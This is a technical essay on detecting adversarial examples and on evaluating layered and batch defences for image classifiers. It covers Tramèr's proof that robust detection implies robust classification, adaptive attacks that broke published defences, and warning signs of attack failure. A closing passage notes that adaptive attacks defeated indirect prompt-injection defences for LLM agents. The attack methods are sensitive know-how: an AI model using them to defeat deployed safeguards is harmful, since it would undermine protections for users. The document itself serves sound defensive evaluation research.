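On CIFAR-10, a budget of 4/255 and a Gaussian kernel on raw pixels with an illustrative bandwidth of 20 give a limit of about 0.15. If the original images are clean, the reasoning from the third-decimal example gives a much tighter limit on the true MMD², about 0.004. A small budget therefore leaves very little evidence for this kind of test.

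The limit is much looser for a kernel that uses the classifier's features. An attack works because the network turns small changes in the pixels into large changes in its output, and this sensitivity also makes L₂ large. The attack can therefore leave evidence in the features, unless the attacker uses part of the budget to remove it.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting whether a single image has been tampered with is as hard as labelling it correctly, apart from a factor of two in distance and the computing time required. Researchers had largely assumed that detection was easier.

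A detector here returns either a label or a rejection. It is robust on a clean input at distance ε if it labels that input correctly, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within ε. The proof turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the detector, and if it returns a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 for an input that it accepts, and return the label of that input.
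3. If the search finds nothing, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust at distance 8 on a photograph of a dog, and an attacker changes the photograph by 4. If the detector rejects the result, the classifier searches everything within 4 of it for an image the detector accepts. The search always finds one, because that region contains the original photograph, which the detector accepts. Everything in the region is also within 4 + 4 = 8 of the original, where the detector never accepts a wrong label, so the classifier answers "dog" whichever image it finds.

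The new classifier is therefore at least as accurate under attacks at ε/2 as the detector is at ε. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

A similar construction works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects any input that lies within ε/2 of an input the classifier labels differently. However, it also rejects clean inputs near a boundary between classes, so it can lose accuracy on clean data.

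The search in the second step makes the new classifier impractical, because nobody knows how to search such a region both exactly and efficiently when the detector is a neural network. Tramèr argues that even a very slow classifier of this kind would be surprising. It needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. Training against attacks can already make a network label every CIFAR-10 training image correctly under attack, but the network still fails on new images. Tramèr leaves open whether extra computing time could make up for limited data.

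### What the published claims would imply

Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he calculated a minimum claimed accuracy under attack by subtracting the false-positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For example, a 2021 detector by Raghuram and colleagues had rates of 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, which gives a minimum of 56%. He then compared each claim with a leading robust classifier at half the distance. The next table gives five of the comparisons, including one for a 2019 detector by Miller and colleagues.

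| Detector | Dataset and distance ε | Claimed accuracy at ε | Classifier's accuracy at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST, L-infinity 0.5 | At least 98% | 94% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, L2 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 2.9 | At least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10, L2 4.0 | At least 56% | 10% |
| Noise test on logits (Roth and colleagues) | CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | At least 66% | 79% |

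The results for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than the one in the comparison. Most of their designers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr read those results as claims about every attack within the distance. Raghuram and colleagues used an adaptive attack, but on MNIST they allowed an L2 distance of 8.9, more than the average distance from an image to the nearest image of another digit. An attacker allowed to make changes that large could often replace a 3 with a real 8, which no detector should reject.

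The comparison can show that a claim is implausible, but a plausible claim may still be false. Roth and colleagues claimed less for their noise test than the matching classifier achieved, and attackers still evaded it. The classifiers in the comparison date from 2019 to 2021, so the gaps may be smaller against newer ones.

Certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof of robustness, give a fairer comparison because a weak attack cannot inflate their figures. On CIFAR-10, a certified classifier reached 39% accuracy at a distance of 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. Detection therefore has a real advantage, since a detector can cover twice the distance at about the same accuracy, which closely matches the factor of two.

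### Where the theorem stops

The theorem concerns detectors that withstand every attack within a given distance. A detector that stops only the attacks used in practice could still be valuable, and its existence would not imply a robust classifier. The proof also requires a measure of distance in which two steps of 4 never add up to more than 8. Tramèr notes that the usual measure for adversarial patches, which counts the neighbouring pixels changed, does not meet this condition.

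Tramèr does not discuss batch detectors, but the proof can be extended to them by treating the whole batch as one large input. Suppose a detector accepts clean batches of 50 images and flags every batch altered within a budget of 8/255 in which more than five labels are wrong. A slow search for an accepted batch within 4/255 would then give at least 45 correct labels out of 50, or 90%. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79% at 4/255. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the search could use the rest of the batch as extra information, but a claim to have such a detector would still be remarkable.

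Designers of batch detectors rarely claim so much. They usually report power on batches in which every input fools the classifier. A detector that flagged every such batch could still accept a batch of 50 with 49 wrong labels, so the same construction would guarantee only one correct label. The theorem therefore does not rule out high power against fully adversarial batches. It is a serious obstacle only when a detector must also catch attacks that fool the classifier on a small share of the inputs, and existing tests already have little power against those attacks.

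## How should a layered defence be tested?

A good test sets the false-positive rate in advance, then measures how often the strongest attack the evaluator can build gets past every layer at once. Building that attack is hard. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen published defences, most of which their designers had already tested against adaptive attacks. All thirteen did substantially worse than originally reported, although the new attacks used only well-known techniques.

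### Set the conditions first

The evaluator starts by writing down the threat model. If the defence has a batch detector, this includes the share of each batch that the attacker supplies. The evaluator should use the perturbation budget at which the designers claim protection, as all thirteen re-tests did.

Next, the evaluator sets the detector's threshold on clean data not used in training, then checks the false-positive rate on other clean data. Vashagh and Razavi-Far, for example, reserved 15% of their training data for setting their verifier's threshold. If the defence has several detectors, a clean input counts as a false positive when any of them flags it.

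Carlini and Wagner suggest also reporting the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 1%, which can be much lower than the detection rate at 5%. On CIFAR-10, the verifier caught 39% of PGD examples at a false-positive rate of 5%, but only 22% at 1%. It caught 2.7% of Carlini–Wagner examples at 5% and 1.4% at 1%, which is about as useful as flagging images at random.

A permutation test controls the false-positive rate of a batch detector in theory, but the evaluator should still run it on clean batches. With 1,000 independent batches, the evaluator can measure a rate of 5% to within about 1.4 percentage points.

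### Attack what the defence relies on

The evaluator should attack each detector separately, to learn what it contributes, and then attack all the layers together. In several cases, a simpler attack on the defence's central assumption succeeded where the original evaluation had failed using an objective with one term for every component.

One 2019 detector relies on two properties of clean images. Random noise rarely changes their labels, but a small step by a deliberate attack can. The designers assumed that no adversarial example would have both properties. They tested the defence with an attack that used a weighted objective with four parts, two of which had no usable gradient. Tramèr and colleagues instead made an adversarial example that the classifier labelled with high confidence, then searched along the line between it and the original image for a point close to the boundary between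 classes, which had both properties. Their attack reduced the defence's accuracy to below 1%, and the detector flagged none of the images.

Another defence combines several networks, computes four loss terms for each class, and rejects inputs with unusual class scores. The designers attacked all the components at once and found no adversarial examples, even with large changes to the inputs. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that only one of the four terms had much influence on the class scores. They optimised that term and evaded the detector by matching the scores of a clean image from another class, which reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1%.

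One defence has a separate detector for each class, and only the predicted class's detector checks the input. Its designers weakened their test by using an attack that tried to fool every detector. Tramèr and colleagues targeted each wrong label in turn, fooling only the classifier and that label's detector, and kept the best result. This reduced the accuracy from 30% to 11%.

Simpler objectives work better partly because each extra term can conflict with the others or introduce an error. Whatever objective the attacker uses, an input counts as a success only if it gets past the complete defence, including any component the objective leaves out.

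### Check whether the attack has failed

A weak attack makes a defence look strong, because the evaluator cannot easily tell whether no adversarial example exists or the search failed to find one. For example, Carlini and Wagner attacked the detector that switches off random parts of the classifier. They first merged the classifier and the detector into one program, as they had for other defences, but the detector still caught 60% of the resulting images. Its score varied so widely in scale that no weight balanced it against the size of the change to the image. They then sampled several fixed versions of the randomised classifier and searched for an image that all of them gave the same wrong label. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

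Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, describe six warning signs that a program can check automatically:

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | A component has no usable gradient | Approximate that component's gradient |
| The loss varies widely between almost identical inputs | Randomness or a very uneven loss | Average over many noisy copies |
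| The search finds an adversarial example but returns a later input that fails | A software error | Keep the best input found |
| The loss is still falling when the search stops | Too few steps, or steps of the wrong size | Adjust the number and size of the steps |
| The result fools a simplified copy but not the real defence | The search ignores part of the defence | Include that part in the objective |
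| The attack fails even with no perturbation budget | The search is stuck | Change the loss |

They recommend checking the first two signs on a few inputs before running the full attack, the next three after it, and the last one if the attack still fails.

An attack that fails even with no limit on changes must be missing solutions, because an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with a clean photograph of a dog, which most detectors would accept. Tramèr and colleagues applied this reasoning to a speech recognition detector that checks whether the first part of a recording produces the same text alone as it does within the whole. The designers' attack sometimes failed without any limit. After Tramèr and colleagues corrected how the attack handled the first part, it always succeeded, with a median change of 46 units compared with 41 for an undefended system.

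A detector that seems robust can fail once flaws in the attack used to test it are fixed. Pintor and colleagues re-tested a detector that, like the outlier class, has an extra output for adversarial inputs. The original attack left its accuracy at 75%, but that attack stopped searching too early and sometimes got stuck on images that the defence rejected. When they gave the attack more steps and a loss that avoided rejection, accuracy fell to 3%.

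They also tried the two versions of PGD from AutoAttack on this detector. PGD with the usual loss reduced accuracy to 2%, but PGD with the newer loss, which resists rescaling of the logits, left it at 20%. On part of the 2019 detector described above, the accuracies were 3% and 68%. The newer loss had been more reliable on ordinary classifiers, so an evaluator should not assume that the best attack on a classifier is also the best on a detector.

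An attack that shows none of the six signs may still be weak. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software testing, which can find known kinds of faults but cannot prove that none remain.

### Count the inputs that get past every layer

The main result should be the joint success rate, the share of attacked inputs that get past every layer. Separate figures for the classifier and the detector can obscure it. Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 images that the classifier labels correctly. A static attack fools the classifier on 900, and the detector flags 810 of those, so 90 get through. A joint attack fools the classifier on 500, and the detector flags 100 of those, so 400 get through. The joint attack has the higher joint success rate, 40% compared with 9%, even though it fools the classifier less often.

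An input is lost if any attack method succeeds on it, so if 30 images appear in both groups of successes, the defence's reported loss should be 46%.

The test should include attack methods that the defender did not use in training, with different objectives and measures of distance. Granese and colleagues give an example with feature squeezing, the detector that uses simplified copies of each image. To catch 95% of CIFAR-10 examples from PGD with the usual loss and an L1 budget, the detector had to flag 25% of clean images. When PGD instead maximised the classifier's uncertainty, the detector had to flag 68%. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) applies the same any-method rule with up to 13 attacks at one budget. These attacks ignore the detector, so a joint attack is still needed.

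Test results also depend on which images are counted. When Granese and colleagues combined all their PGD objectives, feature squeezing had to flag 65% of clean images, slightly fewer than for the uncertainty attack alone, even though adding attacks should never help the defender. This happened because each score leaves out images on which no attack fooled the classifier, so the combined score covers more images, including some that are easier to detect. Dividing by all the attacked images removes this problem.

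### Test batch detectors over a grid

An evaluation of a batch detector needs a table of the detector's power at different batch sizes, shares of clean inputs and mixes of attack methods. For example, an evaluator could use five batch sizes, six clean shares from 0% to 100%, and three kinds of attack: one method alone, an equal mix of two, and a joint attack optimised against the detector's statistical test. The fully clean batches give the false-positive rate.

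This grid has 90 combinations. USAD takes 0.13 seconds to test a CIFAR-10 batch of 50, so at that rate, testing 1,000 batches for each combination would take just over three hours. Crafting the adversarial examples would take longer, especially for the joint attack, which should be optimised again for each clean share.

Zhou and colleagues test only parts of such a grid. In their main experiments, they do not mix attack methods within a batch or hide optimised attacks among clean inputs.

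### How many inputs pass before an alarm?

Power describes one batch, but a defender also needs to know how many adversarial inputs get through before the first alarm. If each batch contains k adversarial inputs, and the batches are independent with the same power, the average is

k × (1 − power) / power

When SAMMD tests batches of 50 inputs, 60% of them ordinary PGD adversarial examples, its measured power is 34.4%. Each batch contains 30 adversarial inputs, so an average of 30 × 0.656 / 0.344, or about 57, get through before SAMMD first flags a batch. There is a 12% chance that the first five batches all pass, which would let 150 adversarial inputs through.

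The same calculation for other clean shares gives:

| Clean share | Adversarial inputs per batch | Passed before SAMMD's first alarm | Passed before USAD's first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 20% | 40 | 25 | 0 |
| 40% | 30 | 57 | 0 |
| 60% | 20 | 82 | 2 |
| 80% | 10 | 182 | 19 |

The independence assumption may be too favourable to the defender. Suppose the detector's power is consistently 60% against half of attackers and 9% against the other half, perhaps because they use different methods. The average power is still about 34%, but the average number of inputs that pass rises from 57 to about 160.

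The figures also assume that the system holds each batch until the test finishes. If it acts on inputs immediately, those in the flagged batch also get through, and the average in the example rises from 57 to 87. This can change which batch size is best. For fully adversarial traffic, if the system holds each batch, SAMMD lets through an average of 24 inputs when batches contain ten inputs and 10 when they contain 50. If the system doesn't hold them, the averages rise to 34 and 60. The smaller batches then let fewer inputs through, but at a 5% false-positive rate they cause five false alarms per 1,000 clean inputs, while the larger batches cause one.

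An alarm is useful only if attacks trigger it more often than clean traffic does. SAMMD flags batches that are 20% adversarial about as often as clean ones, so its alarms don't help the defender detect attacks at that share. It is 8.6 times as likely to flag a batch that is 60% adversarial as a clean one. If one batch in 100 is 60% adversarial and the rest are clean, an alarm raises the probability of an attack from 1% to about 8%, so most alarms would still be false.

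### Can a program run the whole evaluation?

Automated tools can run standard attacks and check for known failures, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that they cannot replace an attack designed for the particular defence. For any fixed attack, a designer can build an otherwise weak defence that stops it. AutoAttack's creators had tested it on four of the thirteen defences, and it only partly succeeded against two that the hand-designed attacks broke completely.

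Language models may be able to do some of the work of designing attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents the description and code of a defence and asked them to write an attack. An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of 24 defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 13% of 51 implementations from real research. The best agent on the research code broke 21%. The models tested were available by March 2025, and later ones may do considerably better. Testers can easily verify a successful attack by running it, but an agent's failure to break a defence is only weak evidence that the defence works.

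Static testing remains common in newer fields. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools, found that most evaluations of their defences used static attacks. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (2025) tested eight defences against malicious instructions hidden in the material such systems read, and all eight failed against adaptive attacks designed for them.

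### Errors that a reader can spot

Readers can find many weaknesses in an evaluation without running any code:

- The adaptive attack does no better than a static one. In one of the thirteen cases, the designers averaged finished adversarial examples instead of attacking the defence's randomised procedure. A proper attack cut accuracy from 57% to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same kind of classifier without the defence.
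- The attacks are similar and stop early. Another defence kept 48% accuracy against several gradient attacks of ten steps each. Larger steps reduced this to 26%, 250 steps to 10%, and three attempts per image to 7%. A different attack method reduced it to zero.
- Accuracy stays high at an enormous budget. One paper reported nearly 40% accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every pixel the same grey. No classifier could recognise such images, so the attack must have failed.
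- The paper gives a detection rate without a false-positive rate. Carlini and Wagner found that the outlier class could detect 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10 only by flagging 40% of clean images.
- The defence includes adversarial training, but the paper does not compare it with adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were less robust than the training by itself.
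- All the results come from MNIST. One detector worked there because attacks changed border pixels that are almost always zero in clean digits. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference.
- A batch detector's results cover only fully adversarial batches, or only one batch size.
- Other researchers cannot run the code. Carlini and colleagues selected 211 papers with public code for their benchmark, but could reproduce only 46 of them. Most of the failures came from outdated software or missing instructions, which do not show that a defence is weak but do prevent outsiders from checking it.
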